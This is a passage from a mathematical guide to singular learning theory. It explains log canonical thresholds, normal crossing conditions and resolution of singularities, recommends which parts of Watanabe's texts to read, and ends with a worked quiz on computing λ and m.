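| m | Largest number of E_j that attain λ and share a real point | 1 |

The units η and b have no entry because a divisor records only orders of vanishing. For the same reason, the coefficients of the relative canonical divisor are well defined even though the Jacobian determinant is not a single function on M. In the blow-up of the plane, the determinant is u in one chart and −s = −uv in the other. These differ by the factor −v, which has no zeros on the overlap, so both give h = 1.

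The name "log canonical threshold" comes from a condition on these coefficients. For a positive number c, geometers call the pair consisting of the space and c times the divisor of K log canonical if

h_j − 2k_j c ≥ −1 for every j.

For the third exceptional curve of the cusp, this means 4 − 12c ≥ −1, or c ≤ 5/12. The largest c that satisfies all the inequalities is the smallest ratio (h_j + 1)/(2k_j). The integral of u_j^(h_j − 2k_j c) near u_j = 0 is finite exactly when the inequality is strict, so the threshold is also the smallest c at which the integral of K(w)^(−c) diverges, which is how λ appeared in the zeta function. For the real threshold, only the divisors with real points count.

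If the prior vanishes somewhere, h_j is the coefficient of E_j in the relative canonical divisor plus the multiplicity of the prior along E_j. In the earlier example with K = x²y² and a prior proportional to (x − y)², the exceptional curve had h = 3, with 1 from the Jacobian and 2 from the prior. A geometry paper that doesn't mention a prior gives the values for a positive prior.

### Two notions of normal crossing

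Geometers usually require *simple* normal crossings, a condition that differs from Watanabe's in two ways. One is that each prime divisor must be smooth, as Matsuki emphasises, so it may not cross itself. Consider the loop-shaped curve y² = x² + x³, which crosses itself at the origin, and let K = (y² − x² − x³)². Near the origin,

y² − x² − x³ = (y − x√(1 + x))(y + x√(1 + x)).

With the two factors as coordinates, K is already in Watanabe's form, with λ = ½ and m = 2. But y² − x² − x³ does not factor as a polynomial, so the curve is one divisor that crosses itself, and a log resolution has to blow up the origin. The new exceptional curve has multiplicity 4 and h = 1. Its ratio is also ½, and it meets each branch of the curve at a separate point, so λ and m do not change.

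The other difference is that simple normal crossing in the complex setting allows coordinates with complex coefficients, while Watanabe needs real ones. Kosta and Windisch prove that if real equations define a log resolution of a real polynomial f, then f is in Watanabe's normal crossing form at every real point of the new space. Their proof is a good example of what a graduate course makes possible. They expand functions in formal power series, which need not converge, find real coordinates among these series, and then use a theorem about analytic spaces to replace them with convergent ones.

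The theorem also needs each prime divisor to have real equations, a condition that the proof uses but the statement omits. Without it, f = x² + y² is a counterexample. Its complex zeros are two smooth lines that cross normally, so the identity map, which has real equations, is already a log resolution. But over the reals, as we saw, x² + y² needs a blow-up. Complex conjugation swaps the two lines, so neither has a real equation and the condition fails. The paper is about products of real linear factors, which satisfy the condition, so the omission does not affect its formulas for them.

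### Reading a paper in the geometers' language

Yano, Maeda and Yamamoto (2024), in *Statistical inference for quantum singular models*, extend Watanabe's theory to the estimation of quantum states from measurements. An appendix reviews the geometry in the language of schemes, and gives the blow-up of d-dimensional space at the origin as

Proj ℝ[X_1, …, X_d, S_1, …, S_d]/(S_iX_j − S_jX_i).

This is the familiar set of pairs consisting of a point with coordinates X_i and a line through the origin with direction S_i. The equations S_iX_j = S_jX_i generalise xy′ = yx′. "Proj" means that only the ratios of the S_i matter. The charts are written as Spec ℝ[x_i, s_1, …], with s_i omitted, where "Spec" denotes the scheme whose coordinates are the variables in the brackets. For X_1² + X_2², we again get 2k = 2, h = 1 and threshold 1.

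The dictionary also helps catch errors. The glossary of the same paper gives λ as the smallest value of (2k_i + 1)/h_i, which would make the threshold 3 in this example. The appendix has the correct formula, (h_i + 1)/κ_i with κ_i = 2k_i. The appendix also refers to the threshold of a subvariety, and λ is described there as the threshold of the set of optimal parameters. But the set alone does not determine λ. The functions a² and a⁴ have the same zeros, but λ is ½ for the first and ¼ for the second. Schemes keep this distinction, because a² = 0 and a⁴ = 0 define different schemes with the same points.

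The quantum problem has two functions to resolve. K measures the divergence between the probabilities of the measurement outcomes, and K^Q, the quantum relative entropy, compares the states themselves. Applying Hironaka's theorem to their product gives a single map that puts both in normal crossing form. Some of Yano and colleagues' results require the exponents of K and K^Q to be equal, and they conjecture that this always holds under the paper's basic conditions.

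An important case needs no schemes and follows from the comparison argument used earlier to replace K with a polynomial. Suppose the model contains the true state, all the states have full rank (as the paper assumes), and the measurement has finitely many outcomes whose probabilities determine the state. Then, near the optimal parameters, K and K^Q are both comparable to the squared distance between the model's density matrix (the matrix that describes a quantum state) and the true one. Their ratio therefore stays between two positive constants, and two products of powers of the same coordinates can have such a ratio only if their exponents agree.

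One quantity in Watanabe's theory, the singular fluctuation ν, has no entry in the dictionary. It measures how much the log likelihood varies over the posterior, and the expected gap between Bayesian forecasting loss on new data and on the training sample is about 2ν/n. Yano and colleagues say its geometric meaning is still unknown. The exponents k and h do not determine it. For example, in the regression y = ax + noise, where the model assumes noise of variance 1 and the true coefficient is zero, K is a constant times a² whatever the true noise variance is, so λ = ½. But ν is ½ if the true variance is 1, and 2 if it is 4.

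## Which parts of Watanabe's texts to read, skim or skip

A newcomer is likely to start with Watanabe's grey book (2009), green book (2018) or 2022 survey. A reader who mainly wants to follow the proof of the free energy formula can leave much of the grey book and most of the green book for later.

### The grey book

The grey book has eight chapters and 276 pages. About a fifth of it is geometry, in chapter 2, *Singularity theory* (pages 48–76), and chapter 3, *Algebraic geometry* (pages 77–104). The section titles below come from a course syllabus with the same title as the book, *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*.

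| Part | On a first pass | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1–1.3 Statistical learning, models, estimation | Skim | Mostly definitions and notation |
| 1.4–1.5 Four main formulas, overview | Read | A preview of the results and the proof |
| 1.6 Probability theory | Skip | Useful for looking things up |
| 2.1–2.3 Analytic functions, analytic sets, singularities | Skim | Vocabulary |
| 2.4–2.6 Resolution, normal crossings, manifolds | Read | Hironaka's theorem and the terms in it |
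| 3.1–3.3 Ideals, real algebraic sets, dimension | Skip | Helps in calculating λ, but the proofs don't need it |
| 3.4–3.6 Projective space, blow-ups, examples | Read | Practice in finding a resolution map |
| 4.1 Schwartz distributions | Skim | The derivative of the volume V(ε) is a good enough substitute |
| 4.2–4.4 State density, Mellin transform, singular integrals | Read | The volume formula |
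| 4.5 Asymptotic expansion and b-function | Leave for later | Another route to the poles |
| 5.1 and 5.3 Convergence in law, empirical processes | Skim | You can accept the convergence of ξ_n |
| 5.2 Function-valued analytic functions | Read | Needed to divide f by u^k |
| 5.4 Fluctuation of Gaussian processes | Skip | Concerns prediction error |
| 6.1–6.2 Standard form, evidence | Read | The free energy formula and its proof |
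| 6.3–6.4 Bayes and Gibbs estimation, maximum likelihood | Skip | Prediction error and point estimates |
| 7 Singular learning machines | Look up your model | Learning coefficients of particular models |
| 8 Singular statistics | Skip | Information criteria and hypothesis tests |

The syllabus quotes Watanabe as saying that readers need no specialised mathematical knowledge. He introduces each field before using it, but chapters 2 to 5 cover geometry, distributions and random functions in only 110 pages. *Learn about SLT*, an online reading guide, warns that the background comes "rather quickly" and that the book is not easy. It recommends chapter 1 for a rough account of how the proofs work. Watanabe's *Introduction* (2009) also describes that chapter as an overview before the rigorous theory.

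The essential geometry sections are easier to read out of order, because Hironaka's theorem comes in section 2.4, before manifolds in 2.6 and blow-ups in 3.5. A reader new to manifolds can start with 2.6, then read 2.4 and 2.5, and go straight on to 3.4. Only two of the fifteen topics in Watanabe's 2021 lecture course are purely geometric, "Algebraic Geometry" and "Resolution of Singularities", and they come immediately before the zeta function.

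Section 6.1 opens the longest chapter, *Singular learning theory* (pages 158–216). It combines the resolution map with the random functions of chapter 5, *Empirical processes* (2009), to produce the standard form. If you get stuck there, you can reread section 2.5 for u^(2k) or section 5.2 for the analytic function a(x,u).

Watanabe's *Preface* (2009) lists four main formulas, and the four sections of chapter 6 cover them in the same order. The free energy formula is in section 6.2, so a reader who wants only that can stop there. The preface describes the learning coefficient as "the maximum pole of the zeta function", which leaves out a minus sign.

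Readers interested in maximum likelihood also need section 6.4. *Estimating the Number of Components in Finite Mixture Models via Variational Approximation* (2024) shows how to use the book for this purpose without repeating its contents. An appendix on the likelihood ratio test cites Theorem 2.3 for Hironaka's theorem, Theorem 6.1 for the normal crossing form of K, and Main Theorem 6.4 for the limit of the test statistic. It mistakenly describes the normal crossing form as uniquely determined by K, when only λ and m are.

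### The green book

Watanabe's *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics* (2018), the green book, requires very little geometry. In the Taylor & Francis listing of its ten chapters, only one section title, "Resolution of Singularities" in chapter 6, comes from algebraic geometry.

| Chapter | Pages | On a first pass | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Definition of Bayesian Statistics | 33 | Skim | Notation |
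| 2 Statistical Models | 31 | Skip | Examples, from the normal distribution to nonparametric mixtures |
| 3 Basic Formula of Bayesian Observables | 31 | Skim | Tools for prediction error |
| 4 Regular Posterior Distribution | 35 | Skim | The classical case, for comparison |
| 5 Standard Posterior Distribution | 41 | Read | The theory when K is already a product of powers |
| 6 General Posterior Distribution | 29 | Read, except the last section | Hironaka's theorem extends chapter 5 to general models |
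| 7 Markov Chain Monte Carlo | 23 | Skip | Computation |
| 8 Information Criteria | 35 | Skip | Applications |
| 9 Topics in Bayesian Statistics | 26 | Skip | Hypothesis tests, phase transitions, hierarchical models |
| 10 Basic Probability Theory | 15 | Look things up | Includes delta functions and empirical processes |

A reader can postpone the geometry, because Watanabe's chapter 5 starts from the normal crossing form and can be followed without knowing what a blow-up is. Chapters 4 and 5 each have a section called "Asymptotic Free Energy", and the two are worth reading side by side. Chapter 4 uses a Gaussian integral for the regular case, while chapter 5 uses the state density function instead.

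In chapter 6 of the green book, you have to accept Hironaka's theorem. Bhattacharya and colleagues quote the chapter's simplified version and apply it by cutting the parameter region into pieces, each with its own change of coordinates. To follow that, you need to know the theorem's conclusion and how the Jacobian enters the integral. Finding λ for a new model takes the ideals and blow-ups in chapter 3 of the grey book, so the green book is not the place to learn it.

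*Learn about SLT* points out two other advantages. Every chapter ends with exercises, and the book covers models that do not contain the true distribution, where the condition of relatively finite variance becomes important. But some of its proofs take technical results from the grey book as given.

### The 2022 survey

The survey is the shortest of the three texts and is free online. The sections to read first are 3, on resolution; 4, on its two uses; and 5.1 and 5.2, which lead to the free energy formula. Readers who know Bayesian statistics can skim section 2. Section 5.3, on cross-validation and prediction error, can be left for later. Watanabe writes θ for the parameter w and π for the prior φ. In the introduction he also states the two obstacles for a general random function, with H in place of K and A_n in place of ξ_n, so the same argument appears twice in different notation.

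The survey refers to the books for several steps, including the continuation of the zeta function, the inversion of the Mellin transform and the proof that λ and m do not depend on the resolution. It also claims that every chart can be a cube [0, 1]^d after "appropriate preparation", without explaining the preparation. Watanabe's 2007 paper, also free, does explain it. The product to be resolved there includes the functions that define W, as in Jin, and also the factor ε − K, because the paper works only where K ≤ ε. The edges of that region then become coordinate hyperplanes too, so cubes are enough.

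There are also slips that can cost a careful reader an hour. Besides the one about the order of a pole, the prior is missing from the equation just before the resolution theorem, where the survey divides prior times likelihood by exp(−nL_n(w_0)) and gets exp(−nK_n(w)) alone. A more serious slip affects maximum likelihood. According to the survey, the expected loss at the best-fitting parameter exceeds the minimum by 1/(2n) times the largest value of ξ_n² over the optimal parameters. The factor should be 1/(4n). To see this, write s = u^k in the standard form, which becomes

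s² − sξ_n/√n.

This is smallest at s = ξ_n/(2√n), where K = s² = ξ_n²/(4n). In a regular one-parameter model that contains the truth, ξ_n² has mean 2 near the optimum, so the average excess loss is 1/(2n), the classical value. The survey's factor would double this average.

Section 5.2 also derives WBIC, which estimates the free energy without requiring λ. WBIC is the average of nL_n(w) over a posterior in which the likelihood is raised to a small power, β = 1/log n, before being multiplied by the prior. Leaving sampling noise aside, the volume formula implies that nK(w) has approximately a gamma distribution with shape λ and rate β under this posterior, so its mean is λ/β = λ log n. WBIC is therefore nL_n(w_0) + λ log n, up to smaller terms, and a computer can estimate it by sampling. The proof uses a resolution map, but computing WBIC doesn't require finding one.

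### Which text to start with

The survey is the best place to start for a reader who has worked through the geometry in the earlier sections, because it sets out the whole argument in order and shows which steps to look up. *Learn about SLT* lists it as advanced material, after introductory posts and pen-and-paper exercises, which is a sensible order for someone who has never seen a blow-up.

A statistician who mostly wants to analyse data will probably prefer the green book. It begins with ordinary Bayesian statistics, works through the regular case and has exercises. It is also the better choice for readers who doubt that their model contains the true distribution.

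The grey book has the full proofs. It is hard to read first, because 110 pages of preparation come before the main theorems and it is easy to forget what the preparation is for. It works much better alongside the survey. When the survey skips a step, the reader can find it in chapters 4 to 6 of the book.

### A readiness test

Find λ and m for each of these functions at the origin. The prior is positive in the first five.

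1. K = x²y⁴
2. K = (x² + y²)²
3. K = (x² + y²)z²
4. K = x²y²z²
5. K = (x − y²)²
6. K = x², with one parameter and a prior proportional to |x|

Fadinger-Held and Windisch collect the rules needed, all familiar from earlier sections, in a single remark.

| K | After a change of coordinates | Ratios | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x²y⁴ | none needed | x: 1/2, y: 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| (x² + y²)² | u⁴(1 + v²)², Jacobian \|u\| | u: 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
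| (x² + y²)z² | u²z²(1 + v²), Jacobian \|u\| | u: 1, z: 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| x²y²z² | none needed | 1/2 for each | 1/2 | 3 |
| (x − y²)² | s², with s = x − y² | s: 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| x², prior \|x\| | none needed | x: (1 + 1)/2 = 1 | 1 | 1 |

Anyone who answers all six questions correctly can go straight to section 3 of the survey or section 6.1 of the grey book.

If you got λ = 1/2 for x²y⁴, you took the larger ratio. If you got 3/4, you added the two ratios, which is the rule for a sum of functions with separate parameters. If you got 1/8, you read the exponent 4 as k, when it is 2k. If you got m = 2, you counted every coordinate that appears instead of only those that attain λ.

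For (x² + y²)², dropping the Jacobian gives λ = 1/4. The pair λ = 1/2, m = 2 is a subtler mistake, since it is the answer over the complex numbers. Over the reals, you can rule it out because K < ε is a disc of radius ε^(1/4), whose area π√ε has no logarithmic factor.

The function (x² + y²)z² is a useful check because forgetting the Jacobian gives the right λ but the wrong m. Without the Jacobian, u has ratio 1/2 instead of 1, so it ties with z. The minimum is still 1/2, but m becomes 2, which would put a false log log n term in the free energy. m is therefore worth reporting even when you only care about λ. An answer of λ = 3/2 comes from adding the ratios instead of taking their minimum, or from using d/2.

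If you wrote m = 2 for x²y²z², you may have confused m with the coefficient m − 1 in the free energy formula. The penalty here is ½ log n − 2 log log n.

The most common wrong answer for (x − y²)² is probably 3/4, which is the value for x² + y⁴. Readers get it by ignoring the cross term −2xy², or by using the Newton polygon without checking its condition. The condition fails here because the roots of (1 − y²)² have multiplicity 2, which is greater than 4/3, the value at which the diagonal enters the polygon. Another wrong answer, 1, comes from blowing up the origin and stopping while the leftover factor still has a zero. No blow-up is needed, because the optimal parameters form a smooth parabola. Anyone who missed this should review coordinate changes before attempting a neural network.

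For x² with prior |x|, the answer 1/2 means you read h from the Jacobian alone. The prior on the interval from −1 to 1 is exactly |x|, and the probability that x² < ε is ε, so λ = 1. This is larger than d/2 = 1/2, which is possible because the prior vanishes at the optimum. (The function |x| has a corner at zero, so it is not analytic. That does no harm, because the theorem's form for the prior and Jacobian already contains an absolute value.)

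For a harder problem, square a function that Fadinger-Held and Windisch resolve: K = (xy + yz + zx)². The optimal parameters form a double cone with a singular point at the origin. Blowing up the origin with y = xv and z = xs gives

K = x⁴(v + s + vs)², with Jacobian x².

The ratio for x is 3/4. The derivatives of v + s + vs are both zero only at v = s = −1, where the function equals −1, so the function can serve as a coordinate wherever it is zero, with ratio 1/2. The other charts are the same by symmetry, so λ = 1/2 and m = 1, as at the smooth points of the cone. Readers who expected the singular point to lower λ are still partly confusing the two meanings of "singular".
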